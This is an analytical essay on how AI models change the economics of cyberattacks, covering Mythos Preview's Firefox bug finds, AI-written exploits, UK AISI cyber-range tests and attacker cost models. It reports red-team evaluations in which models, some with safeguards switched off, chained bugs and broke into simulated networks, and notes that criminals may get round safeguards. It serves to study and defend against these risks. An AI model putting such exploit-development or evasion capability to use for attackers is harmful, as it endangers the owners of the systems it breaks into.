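In an April 2026 announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), Mozilla credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 with finding bugs that led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released that month, fixed 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's security fixes rose from 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

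| How the bugs came to light | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other language models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods at Mozilla | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Language models therefore accounted for at least four-fifths of the total. Of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning that normal behavior such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Most would not have let an attacker take over a computer on their own, because Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, and an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to escape it.

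Mozilla has published details of twelve of the bugs it fixed in this period, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. One of the twelve could have let a hijacked web page process send a wallpaper image to the browser's more privileged main process to decode. The error is that the main process trusts the image. Nothing crashes as a result, so a fuzzer has no way to detect it.

Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in the main process. Mozilla had responded by making those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case. According to its logs, the models tried the same method many times without success. A design change like this removes a whole family of bugs, so more computing can't help an attacker find another one.

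### The model or the money

Mozilla's fixes rose from about 25 a month to 423, but Mozilla also searched much harder, with more than 100 people contributing code to the effort. The increase therefore doesn't prove that Mythos searches 17 times as well as older methods.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked for the same effect across 21 organizations, some of which had early access to Mythos. Their count of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organizations searching important software, and OpenAI had a similar program. Epoch AI concluded that nobody could say how much better Mythos was at finding vulnerabilities with the same budget.

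Further evidence suggests that earlier models could already do much of this work. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models recognized several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. But recognizing a vulnerability is easier than finding it if somebody has already picked out the right piece of code.

The other case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked pieces of software. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four errors that turned out not to be real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than the earlier tools had.

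Mythos brought a clearer gain in sorting bug reports. It is good at proving that a bug is real by building a working demonstration, and companies including Cloudflare found that it raised few false alarms. It was also better at judging how serious each bug was. Both abilities save time for the people who read the reports, whose limited time had also held back fuzzing.

### What one vulnerability costs

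Few published figures relate spending to the number of vulnerabilities found. One came from DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025. The finalists used language models, fuzzers and other tools to search real open-source software in which the organizers had planted errors. They found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. That is not the cost per vulnerability, and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

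The credits for Mythos allow a cruder estimate. Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's review, says the model found thousands of vulnerabilities. If participants used the full $100 million and found only 2,000, each would have cost $50,000. The true cost could be much lower if they found more or used fewer credits, or higher if they spent a lot of their own money.

Neither number includes the cost of labor. If we assume that an engineer costs $1,000 a day and spends two days checking and fixing each bug, the labor for Mozilla's 423 fixes would have cost about $850,000. At $152 a bug, the search would have cost about $64,000, so free computing would have reduced the total by about 7%.

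A fall in the price of searching for bugs matters more to an attacker than to a defender, because the attacker needs only a few good bugs and doesn't pay to fix them.

### More bugs in public, slightly more attacks

Industry-wide figures have moved in the same direction as Mozilla's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the first eight months of 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August.

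Google also compared vulnerabilities that AI had probably found with the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). In the AI-found group, 50% would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found group as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others.

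That leaves about 3% above medium risk in each group, so AI has not produced an unusual proportion of the most dangerous bugs. It has mostly shifted finds from low to medium risk. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers usually pointing their agents at important software. It also warns that public records undercount bugs found with AI, since nobody has to say how they found a bug. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the number of high-risk vulnerabilities grew from 131 in January to 350 in August, partly because more software makers reported vulnerabilities and a few disclosed many at once.

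Attackers have started to search this way too. The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack* (May 2026) describes the first group that Google caught using AI to find a zero-day and turn it into an attack. Google says it stopped the attack before it began. Groups backed by China and North Korea are also using AI to look for vulnerabilities.

So far the effect on zero-day attacks has been small. Attackers exploited an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January to August 2026. The 2026 average was about nine through July, but August had 22. One bad month could be chance or the start of a rise that lags the growth in discoveries. Most of the growth in exploited vulnerabilities came from n-days, which an attacker doesn't have to discover.

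VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, found that attackers had used only 1% of those discovered by AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But attackers use few vulnerabilities of any kind, and VulnCheck also found that those discovered by AI were just as likely to be exploited as others in the first half of 2026 (CyberScoop, *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*).

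### Whether the returns shrink again

The formula for fuzzing also applies to running a language model many times on the same code, where *p* is the chance that one run finds a particular bug and *n* is the number of runs. If some bugs are easy for the model to find and others are very hard, doubling the number of runs will again find only a few more. Curl seems to be near the point where extra runs add little, since several tools had searched it before Mythos did.

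A better model changes the values of *p*, as a better fuzzer does. AI departs from the older pattern because one new model can improve the search in every program at once, whereas a company used to need a specialist to write a better fuzzer for each kind of software. AI companies can produce that improvement by using computing power to train the model. Mozilla says that switching to a new model was trivial once its system was running. Attackers and defenders who rent the model both benefit.

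Estimates of how many bugs remain for better models to find depend on judgment. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, calls the defects "finite" and thinks defenders can find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla had not seen a bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Its engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found all the bugs.

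Chauvin guesses that Mythos, together with earlier models and tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. He argues that nobody had properly searched most of that code before, and that severe vulnerabilities are usually easy to spot once someone reads the right lines. If so, no later model will find as many old bugs as Mythos did. He makes an exception for a few types, including use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has released, and race conditions, which depend on exact timing.

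Mozilla's list casts some doubt on that reasoning. At least five of the twelve published bugs are use-after-free errors, and two involve race conditions. Chauvin expected these types to be hard to see, so Mythos and the other models found more than the obvious bugs, and later models may find bugs that are even harder to see. But the sample is small, and Mozilla may have favored striking examples when choosing it.

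Even if Chauvin is right, enough bugs remain for an attack. If the 180 high-severity bugs in Firefox 150 were 70% to 80% of the total, between 45 and 77 would be left, and an attacker could succeed by combining a handful of them.

New code also brings new bugs. Mozilla plans to have models check every change when programmers submit it, before it reaches users. An attacker would then have to find what the defender's model missed, much as Google's imaginary attacker did with a fuzzer. Defenders would also have the advantage of searching first in code that nobody set up for fuzzing, as long as somebody pays for the search and has time to fix the bugs it finds.

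## Skilled people: turning a vulnerability into a working attack

Most bugs that a fuzzer or language model finds would let an attacker do little more than crash a program. Taking control of the machine requires an exploit. Until recently, few people could write a good one, and faster computers did little to help them.

### From a crash to control

In the 1990s, an attacker who could make a program write past the end of its memory could often take over the machine by hiding instructions in the extra text and getting the processor to run them. Makers of processors, operating systems and browsers have since added protections. Processors now block instructions stored in memory reserved for data from running. Operating systems load programs at random addresses, so an attacker doesn't know where anything is in memory. Browsers run web pages in a sandbox.

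An attacker therefore usually needs several errors that work together. Taking over a phone through its browser might require one error that corrupts memory, another that reveals memory addresses, and a third that allows escape from the sandbox. Each step has to leave the browser running, or the next one can't begin.

Random addresses work like a short secret key, and attackers could once find them by brute force. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Hovav Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server on a 32-bit computer, which allowed only 16 bits of randomness. Guessing took less than four minutes on average. A 64-bit Linux system typically uses 28 bits, so guessing at the same rate would take about ten days and crash part of the server more than 100 million times. A faster computer would not help much, because the attacker has to send every guess to the victim's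 machine.

An intruder who gets in still has to learn how that particular network works, including which accounts have broad permissions and where the valuable files are. Companies pay penetration testers to attempt this with permission. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes their work as mostly manual exploration, in a field that is hard to enter and short of workers. A fuzzer can run unattended because a crash shows that an input worked. An intruder gets no such signal on an unfamiliar network, so before language models there was little for a computer to search automatically.

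Automation even created more work for experts. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, by Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, divides hackers into apprentices, who run existing tools; journeymen, who can modify a program so that the tools work on it; and masters, who build new tools. In its example, a fuzzer finds six inputs that crash a browser, but the journeyman who set it up can't exploit any of them and passes the problem to a master. Becoming a master can take years of practice and coaching, so an attacker can't quickly train more of them.

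### Three weeks to write, seven years of use

The best data on exploit writing come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they call BUSBY. More than half of the vulnerabilities were still publicly unknown at the end of that period. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, BUSBY's members were active in the white market and in the gray market, which mainly supplies governments.

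After finding a usable vulnerability, BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn it into a fully working exploit. They finished almost a third of the exploits within a week, but a tenth took more than 90 days, and one took 955.

The exploits then lasted a long time. On average, a vulnerability became publicly known 6.9 years after it was discovered. A quarter became known within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Others found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stockpile in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

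To explain this low overlap, Ablon and Bogart suggest that software may contain so many vulnerabilities that two groups seldom find the same one, or that the vulnerabilities may be very hard to find. Groups may also search differently, since fuzzing often finds different bugs from manual analysis. Whatever the reason, an attacker with a few good exploits could use them for years, so three weeks of expert work had a lasting benefit.

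BUSBY was probably better than most groups. Exploits that it bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, and in the presentation *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) warns against applying the results to groups with different kinds of data. The study also predates defenders' use of AI models to search old code, which has probably increased the share of a stockpile that others find each year.

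Expertise could also go out of date. Ablon's presentation shows that protections introduced around 2007 changed the kind of memory error that exploit writers used. Attackers had to relearn some of their skills each time defenders added a protection, but they needed no retraining to run their old programs on a faster processor.

### What buyers pay

If many people could write exploits, competition would push the price of an exploit toward the cost of the labor. At an assumed $1,000 a day, 22 days of work costs $22,000. Brokers who buy zero-day exploits for resale have offered far more, especially for iPhone exploits.

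| Year | Source of the price | Price for an iPhone exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | *Forbes* survey of the market | $100,000 to $250,000 |
| 2015 | Zerodium, a US broker | up to $500,000 |
| 2016 | Zerodium | up to $1.5 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | up to $2 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates | $5 million to $7 million |

The price rose at least twentyfold in 12 years, while computing kept getting cheaper. Some of that increase came from better products, since the most expensive exploits work without the victim clicking anything. More governments were also buying. These prices are advertised offers, which can differ from what buyers pay. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times Zerodium's 2016 prices.

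An iPhone attack may need several exploits, and the researcher must also find the vulnerabilities and pay for failed attempts. But even ten times the assumed labor cost would be only $220,000, about a seventh of Zerodium's 2016 offer. Ablon and Bogart conclude that most of the price of a zero-day exploit comes from its value to the buyer and the lack of supply, not from labor. Prices are therefore a better measure than wages of how scarce the skill is.

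According to the same study, any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. A few million dollars is a small expense for a large state, so if exploits were the only obstacle, many governments would have strong hacking forces.

### Stuxnet, cyber commands and Conti

In 2009 and 2010 a program called Stuxnet damaged about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It used four zero-days in Microsoft Windows, and most experts believe the United States and Israel made it. The exploits only got the program onto the computers. Its makers also had to understand the industrial equipment well enough to damage it without alerting the operators. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet on centrifuges almost identical to Iran's.

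In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University estimated both sides' costs and concluded that the operation very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She argues that the cost of a cyber operation depends mainly on how well an organization manages complex technology, and that attacks often succeed because defenders manage theirs badly. Causing precise physical damage is especially difficult.

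Stuxnet may still have been a good investment. Slayton estimated that each side valued what was at stake at about a hundred times its costs, so the expense was unlikely to make either side give up. Stuxnet was also unusual because the attackers needed centrifuges to practice on, while a gang that only wants to encrypt a hospital's files doesn't need such specialized equipment.

*No Shortcuts* (2022), by ETH Zurich researcher Max Smeets, examines what governments need to carry out cyber attacks. Many governments have announced military cyber commands, but few are known to have carried out disruptive attacks. Smeets lists five requirements: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organization that can coordinate them. The people include testers, system administrators, linguists and lawyers as well as hackers. A government can buy an exploit, but it has to build most of the rest itself,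 and Smeets argues that this keeps many states from developing the ability to attack.

Criminal gangs need organizations too. In February 2022 a Ukrainian researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti, a ransomware group that had declared its support for Russia's invasion. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Conti Ransomware Group Diaries, Part II* (2022) that the group's salaried staff varied from 65 to more than 100. It had separate teams of programmers, testers and penetration testers, and a human resources department that searched for recruits on ordinary job sites. Lower-level staff worked a five-day week for $1,000 to $2,000 a month, and many soon quit.

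Chainalysis estimated that victims paid Conti at least $180 million in 2021. Paying 100 people $2,000 a month each would have taken $2.4 million a year, little more than 1% of that income. Senior members earned more, but the group could still have afforded many more employees. The difficulty was finding and keeping competent people willing to do the work, and cheaper computers could not solve that problem.

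### Kits for people without the skill

Attackers can also reuse someone else's exploit. Metasploit, a free collection of exploits that the American programmer H. D. Moore released in 2003, lets a tester select one and run it against a machine. Happe and colleagues say that it gave many more people access to exploits, but only the exploits in a fixed collection, and the user still had to choose the target.

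Criminals rented similar products. A kit called Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, tried to infect the computers of people who visited a web page it controlled. It cost $1,500 a year and mostly exploited known vulnerabilities in browser add-ons such as Java. In January 2013 Krebs reported that Blackhole's author had set aside $100,000 to buy new browser exploits and was also linked to a more exclusive kit called Cool. Cool had newer exploits and cost $10,000 a month, 80 times as much as Blackhole.

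Cheap exploit kits increased the number of crude attacks because they let anyone aim the same old exploits at millions of people. Those exploits failed against anyone who had installed the patches. The kits' popularity also helped defenders, since a security company that obtained one copy could learn to recognize attacks by everyone who had bought that kit. And the kits only infected machines, so a buyer still needed a skilled intruder to explore a company's network.

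The expertise also stayed with Blackhole's author. After Russian police arrested the author in October 2013, the updates stopped and customers soon moved to other kits. AI-assisted attacks have so far been similarly crude. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in them since September 2026, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

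### Models that write exploits

An AI agent can write a new exploit for a specific case, which a kit can't. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on the blog Schneier on Security, predicted that AI could make rare expertise widely available. Tests in 2026 support much of that prediction.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers gave models vulnerabilities that already had public fixes. A fix shows roughly where the error is, so the test mainly measured the work that took BUSBY a median of 22 days. The vulnerabilities became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized an existing exploit.

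The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits for Firefox in about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each.

Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview had to work from the compiled program, a rough machine translation of it back into code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short public notice. The test covered 21 flaws in the kernel, the most privileged part of Windows, each of which would let someone with an ordinary account become an administrator. The model located 18 of them in under six hours. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that its first demonstration attack was ready after 31 minutes, and SecurityWeek reports that it completed eight full exploits within 18 hours.

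The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* counts all 18 as exploits, though only eight gave the attacker administrator rights. It puts the cost below $2,000 per exploit, less than a tenth of the $22,000 that 22 days of labor would cost at the wage assumed above. It also notes that Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the flaws. Microsoft may need to revise its ratings if it assumed the attacker would be a person with limited time.

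The test covers only part of an attack. This kind of Windows flaw is useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026) points out that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Joining several bugs together used to require the most skill. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers were particularly worried that Mythos Preview could do this too. The model could turn a bug into a limited capability, such as reading memory that should be off limits, and combine several such capabilities into a complete attack.

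By October 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model had gone further, developing five multi-step attacks from vulnerabilities it had found itself, according to Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026). Two would take effect after a single click, one in Chrome and one in Safari. A third would let an attacker run code on a Linux machine without any action by the user. A fourth bypassed an Android lock screen, and the fifth disabled Windows machines remotely. In its 2024 price list, Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit and up to $3.5 million for a Safari exploit. These prices should fall sharply if such models become widely available.

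Less restricted models can already do some of this work. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned published Firefox fixes into one-click exploits for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The developer of a downloadable model can't cut off a user who misuses it.

AI models still have room to improve on harder tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an exploit-writing test, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another exploit-writing test. The older ExploitBench questions may have become too easy, or some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. The newer version better measures what the model can do with a vulnerability nobody has written about.

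### More tokens, more success

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how a model's success depends on the computing power used for each attempt. It measures that computing power in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging a little less than a word. A model uses tokens to read files and tool output, reason about them and write commands.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI's limit was 50 million tokens per attempt. Older models soon stopped improving, but models released around November 2025 continued to benefit. Across AISI's tasks, the success rate was approximately

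*a* + *b* × log₂(tokens),

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the budget therefore added about *b* percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Using 25 times as many tokens raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If that pattern held, raising it another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

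Fuzzing has the same kind of diminishing returns, but an attacker with a language model starts with much lower costs. AISI's average attempt at 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average rate, the 1.25 billion tokens in the example would cost about $250, which even a small gang could afford, while the attacker's next five bugs in the fuzzing example cost $500 million each.

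Better models have helped more than bigger budgets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* fixed the budget at 2.5 million tokens and measured how long a task could be, in human expert time, before a model's success rate fell below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the limit was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, each of which should take an expert at least eight hours.

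Six tasks are too few to set a precise limit, and AISI had timed few people on them. But because the token budget stayed the same, the improvement must have come from better models, not from using more tokens per attempt. An attacker may gain more by waiting a few months for a better model than by buying ten times as many tokens today.

### Breaking into a simulated company

Short tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a long intrusion, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network. According to The Decoder, the best models averaged about 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 100 million tokens. AISI found that performance would probably keep improving with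 more tokens.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range has stronger protections, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
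| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Kits could not adapt to an unfamiliar network in this way.

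GPT-6.2 Astra thus cost about $11 an hour. Conti's lower-level staff earned roughly $6 to $12 an hour if they worked full time, so the model was no cheaper by the hour. But a gang with access to such a model could start a hundred copies in an afternoon for about $17,000, without recruiting or training anyone, and stop them when the job was done. Using the model in place of staff raises *s*, computing's share of the cost in the cost formula.

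AISI tested a pre-release copy of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, a version not everyone can buy. The public model should refuse much of this work, although criminals may find ways around the safeguards or wait for a downloadable model of similar ability.

### An empty security desk

The biggest gap in these tests is that nobody was defending the networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's earlier ranges also had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real company, a single suspicious login can lead someone to disconnect a machine and end the attack.

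A faster attack gives defenders less time to notice it. If a security team has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours goes unnoticed about 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 11% of the time. If the chance is 20% an hour, the 15.4-hour attack goes unnoticed only about 3% of the time. The 5% and 20% are assumptions, and a faster model might also be more likely to be noticed in any given hour. If it isn't, speed makes an attack harder to stop as well as cheaper.

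On the one available measure of stealth, AI models improved much less than they did at the other attack skills tested. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved every task in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could endanger real systems but found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

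A newer model has already replaced the one that produced these results, and Irregular's hardened targets differed from Zero Energy. AISI plans to add active defenses to its ranges. Until it does, the tests show that computing power can replace the person who breaks in when nobody is watching, but they don't show how often it can do so when that person has to stay hidden.

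## Reaching victims and choosing which are worth it

The models that broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated companies started with access to the network, but a real attacker first has to reach a victim. With the internet, finding machines took almost no effort. Judging whether their owners had anything worth taking still took labor, which probably protected many people with poor security.

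### From 20 seconds a call to a million probes a second

In the 1980s, many companies attached modems to their computers so that staff could dial in. An attacker could have a program call every number in an area and record which ones a modem answered. The practice became known as war dialing after the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager reaches a military computer this way.

*Cold calls uncover vulnerable computers* (Garfinkel, 1998) describes a survey by Peter Shipley, a security consultant in Berkeley. Over two years, three laptops in Shipley's spare bedroom dialed 2,594,149 numbers in the San Francisco Bay Area and found 25,058 modems. About 250 of the computers behind them had no security. One open line led to the Oakland Fire Department's dispatch system. The survey took about 850,000 minutes of machine time, or about 20 seconds per number dialed and 57 hours per unprotected computer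 found. A faster processor would have made little difference, because the laptops spent most of that time waiting for a person or modem to answer.

Probing an internet address takes far less time than dialing a telephone number. IPv4, the older and still common kind of address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) introduced a free program that probes every public IPv4 address from one ordinary server in about 44 minutes. That was 1,300 times faster than Nmap, the standard scanner.

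The gain came from the program's design. Nmap keeps a record of each connection so it can resend lost probes. ZMap keeps no such records, and a single probe per address still finds about 98% of the machines that are listening. ZMap steps through the addresses by repeatedly multiplying by a fixed number and taking the remainder after division by 4,294,967,311, the smallest prime above 2^32. With a suitable multiplier, this visits every address once in scrambled order, so ZMap stores only the multiplier, the starting address and the current one. The scrambling also keeps the probes from overloading any one network.

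One server sending 1.4 million probes a second did the work of nearly 28 million of Shipley's laptops. Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues later cut the scan to four and a half minutes by improving the program and using a connection ten times as fast.

Some services and machines are still hard to find by scanning. Each address has 65,536 ports, which are numbered entrances for different services, and a scan normally checks one port at a time. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 3% of web services use the standard port. Checking every port on every IPv4 address would take one machine about 205 days even at the faster speed. The newer IPv6 addresses are much harder to scan because a single home network often has 2^64 of them, which would take about 39,000 years to check. Longer addresses protect machines much as a longer key protects a cipher,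 though many machines with an IPv6 address can still be reached through IPv4.

Defenders also scan the internet. By early 2024, the scanning tool ZMap accounted for more than a third of all internet-wide scanning traffic, and most of that ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers. The largest source was a Palo Alto Networks product that shows companies which of their own machines are exposed. Attackers also use ZMap, and two botnets built it into their malware between 2021 and 2023. The traffic figures exclude copies of ZMap altered to remove its identifying mark.

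In 2013 the ZMap team found 3.4 million devices with known vulnerabilities in UPnP, a system that lets home devices find each other. An attacker with the same list would have known how to get into millions of devices, but not which of their owners had anything worth stealing.

### Who is worth an hour of work

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that not every user can face an attacker who tries every method until one works, though security textbooks often assume such an attacker. The internet had about two billion users, so even two million attackers would have had a thousand users each. Most people neglected basic precautions and still escaped harm.

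Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains this by how an attack's cost grows with the number of people it reaches. Reaching twice as many people costs only slightly more in a mass attack, such as spam or a worm, but twice as much in a targeted attack, which needs work for each victim.

The Storm botnet's drug spam campaign sent roughly 350 million messages and produced about $2,700 in orders, so it would have broken even if each message cost about 0.0008 cents. An attacker who spends an hour on each person, valued at the US minimum wage of $7.25, could approach fewer than 380 people for $2,700. To break even, the attacker would have to earn an average of $7.25 from each person approached, including those who don't fall for it.

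Better deception only partly makes up for a targeted attacker's smaller audience. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, cites an experiment in which personal details raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. That 4.5-fold gain helps little if a rival reaches 100,000 times as many people. Mass attackers also flood the market with stolen accounts, which lowers the price of anything a targeted attacker steals from ordinary users. A targeted attacker therefore needs victims worth far more than average and a way to recognize them from outside.

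Mass attackers, by contrast, can't afford any step that needs a person. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth. Mass attacks are also easy to notice, because any attack that reaches millions of people soon reaches a security company.

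### When an attempt costs $5 instead of $500

Like a single password guess, an attack for profit makes sense when

*p* × *G* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain from a success, and *C* is the cost of an attempt, including the cost of choosing the victim and collecting the money. The table assumes that 5% of attempts succeed. The victims and amounts are invented.

| Victim | Gain from a success | Average profit per attempt at $500 | Average profit per attempt at $5 |
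|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of an email account | $20 | −$499 | −$4 |
| Household with some savings | $1,000 | −$450 | $45 |
| Dental practice | $6,000 | −$200 | $295 |
| Manufacturer with 200 employees | $100,000 | $4,500 | $4,995 |
| Hospital group | $1,000,000 | $49,500 | $49,995 |

When an attempt costs $500, a victim has to be worth more than $10,000 to be profitable. At $5 an attempt, the threshold falls to $100. This barely changes the profit from the hospital group, which was already an attractive target, but it makes the dental practice and the household profitable for the first time.

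In practice, the old threshold was probably higher than $10,000. A gang that can make only a few hundred attempts a year will choose the richest victims it can find, so a firm worth $12,000 to the gang may escape even though attacking it would be profitable. Cheap automated attempts would also remove that protection.

The table also assumes the attacker knows what each victim is worth. Suppose only 1 person in 10,000 would yield any money, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. Herley shows that the attacker must then find a visible feature about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else.

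Few tests are that good. Herley cites figures for mammograms, which detect 94% of cancers and give a false alarm for 6.5% of healthy women. If an attacker applied an equally accurate test to ten million people, it would flag 940 of the 1,000 profitable ones and about 650,000 others. The attacker would make about 690 attempts for each success. Each success would cost about $346,000 at $500 an attempt, but about $3,500 at $5 an attempt. Cheaper attempts therefore reduce the need to choose victims well.

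### Why scam letters sound absurd

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses the same reasoning to explain why so many emails promising a share of a hidden fortune name Nigeria, the country people most associate with this fraud. In a collection it cites, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% named a different West African country.

Sending the letter costs almost nothing, but a person has to handle the long correspondence that follows each reply. Someone who exchanges messages for two weeks and then becomes suspicious has taken up the scammer's time and sent no money. An absurd letter puts off most of these people at the start, so the scammer spends time mainly on the most gullible.

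Suppose a plausible letter draws 10,000 replies, and 20 of those people eventually pay $2,000 each. An absurd letter draws 500 replies, and 12 of those people pay the same amount. If handling a reply costs $5, the plausible letter loses $10,000 and the absurd one earns $21,500. If a language model handles replies for five cents each, the plausible letter earns $39,500 and the absurd one about $24,000. On these invented numbers, AI would give scammers a reason to write more believable letters.

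Herley's explanation fits the economics, but he had no data on which letters succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that inexperienced scammers may copy a familiar format and earn little, while a few skilled ones make more money with other stories. Counting the letters sent can't show which explanation is right.

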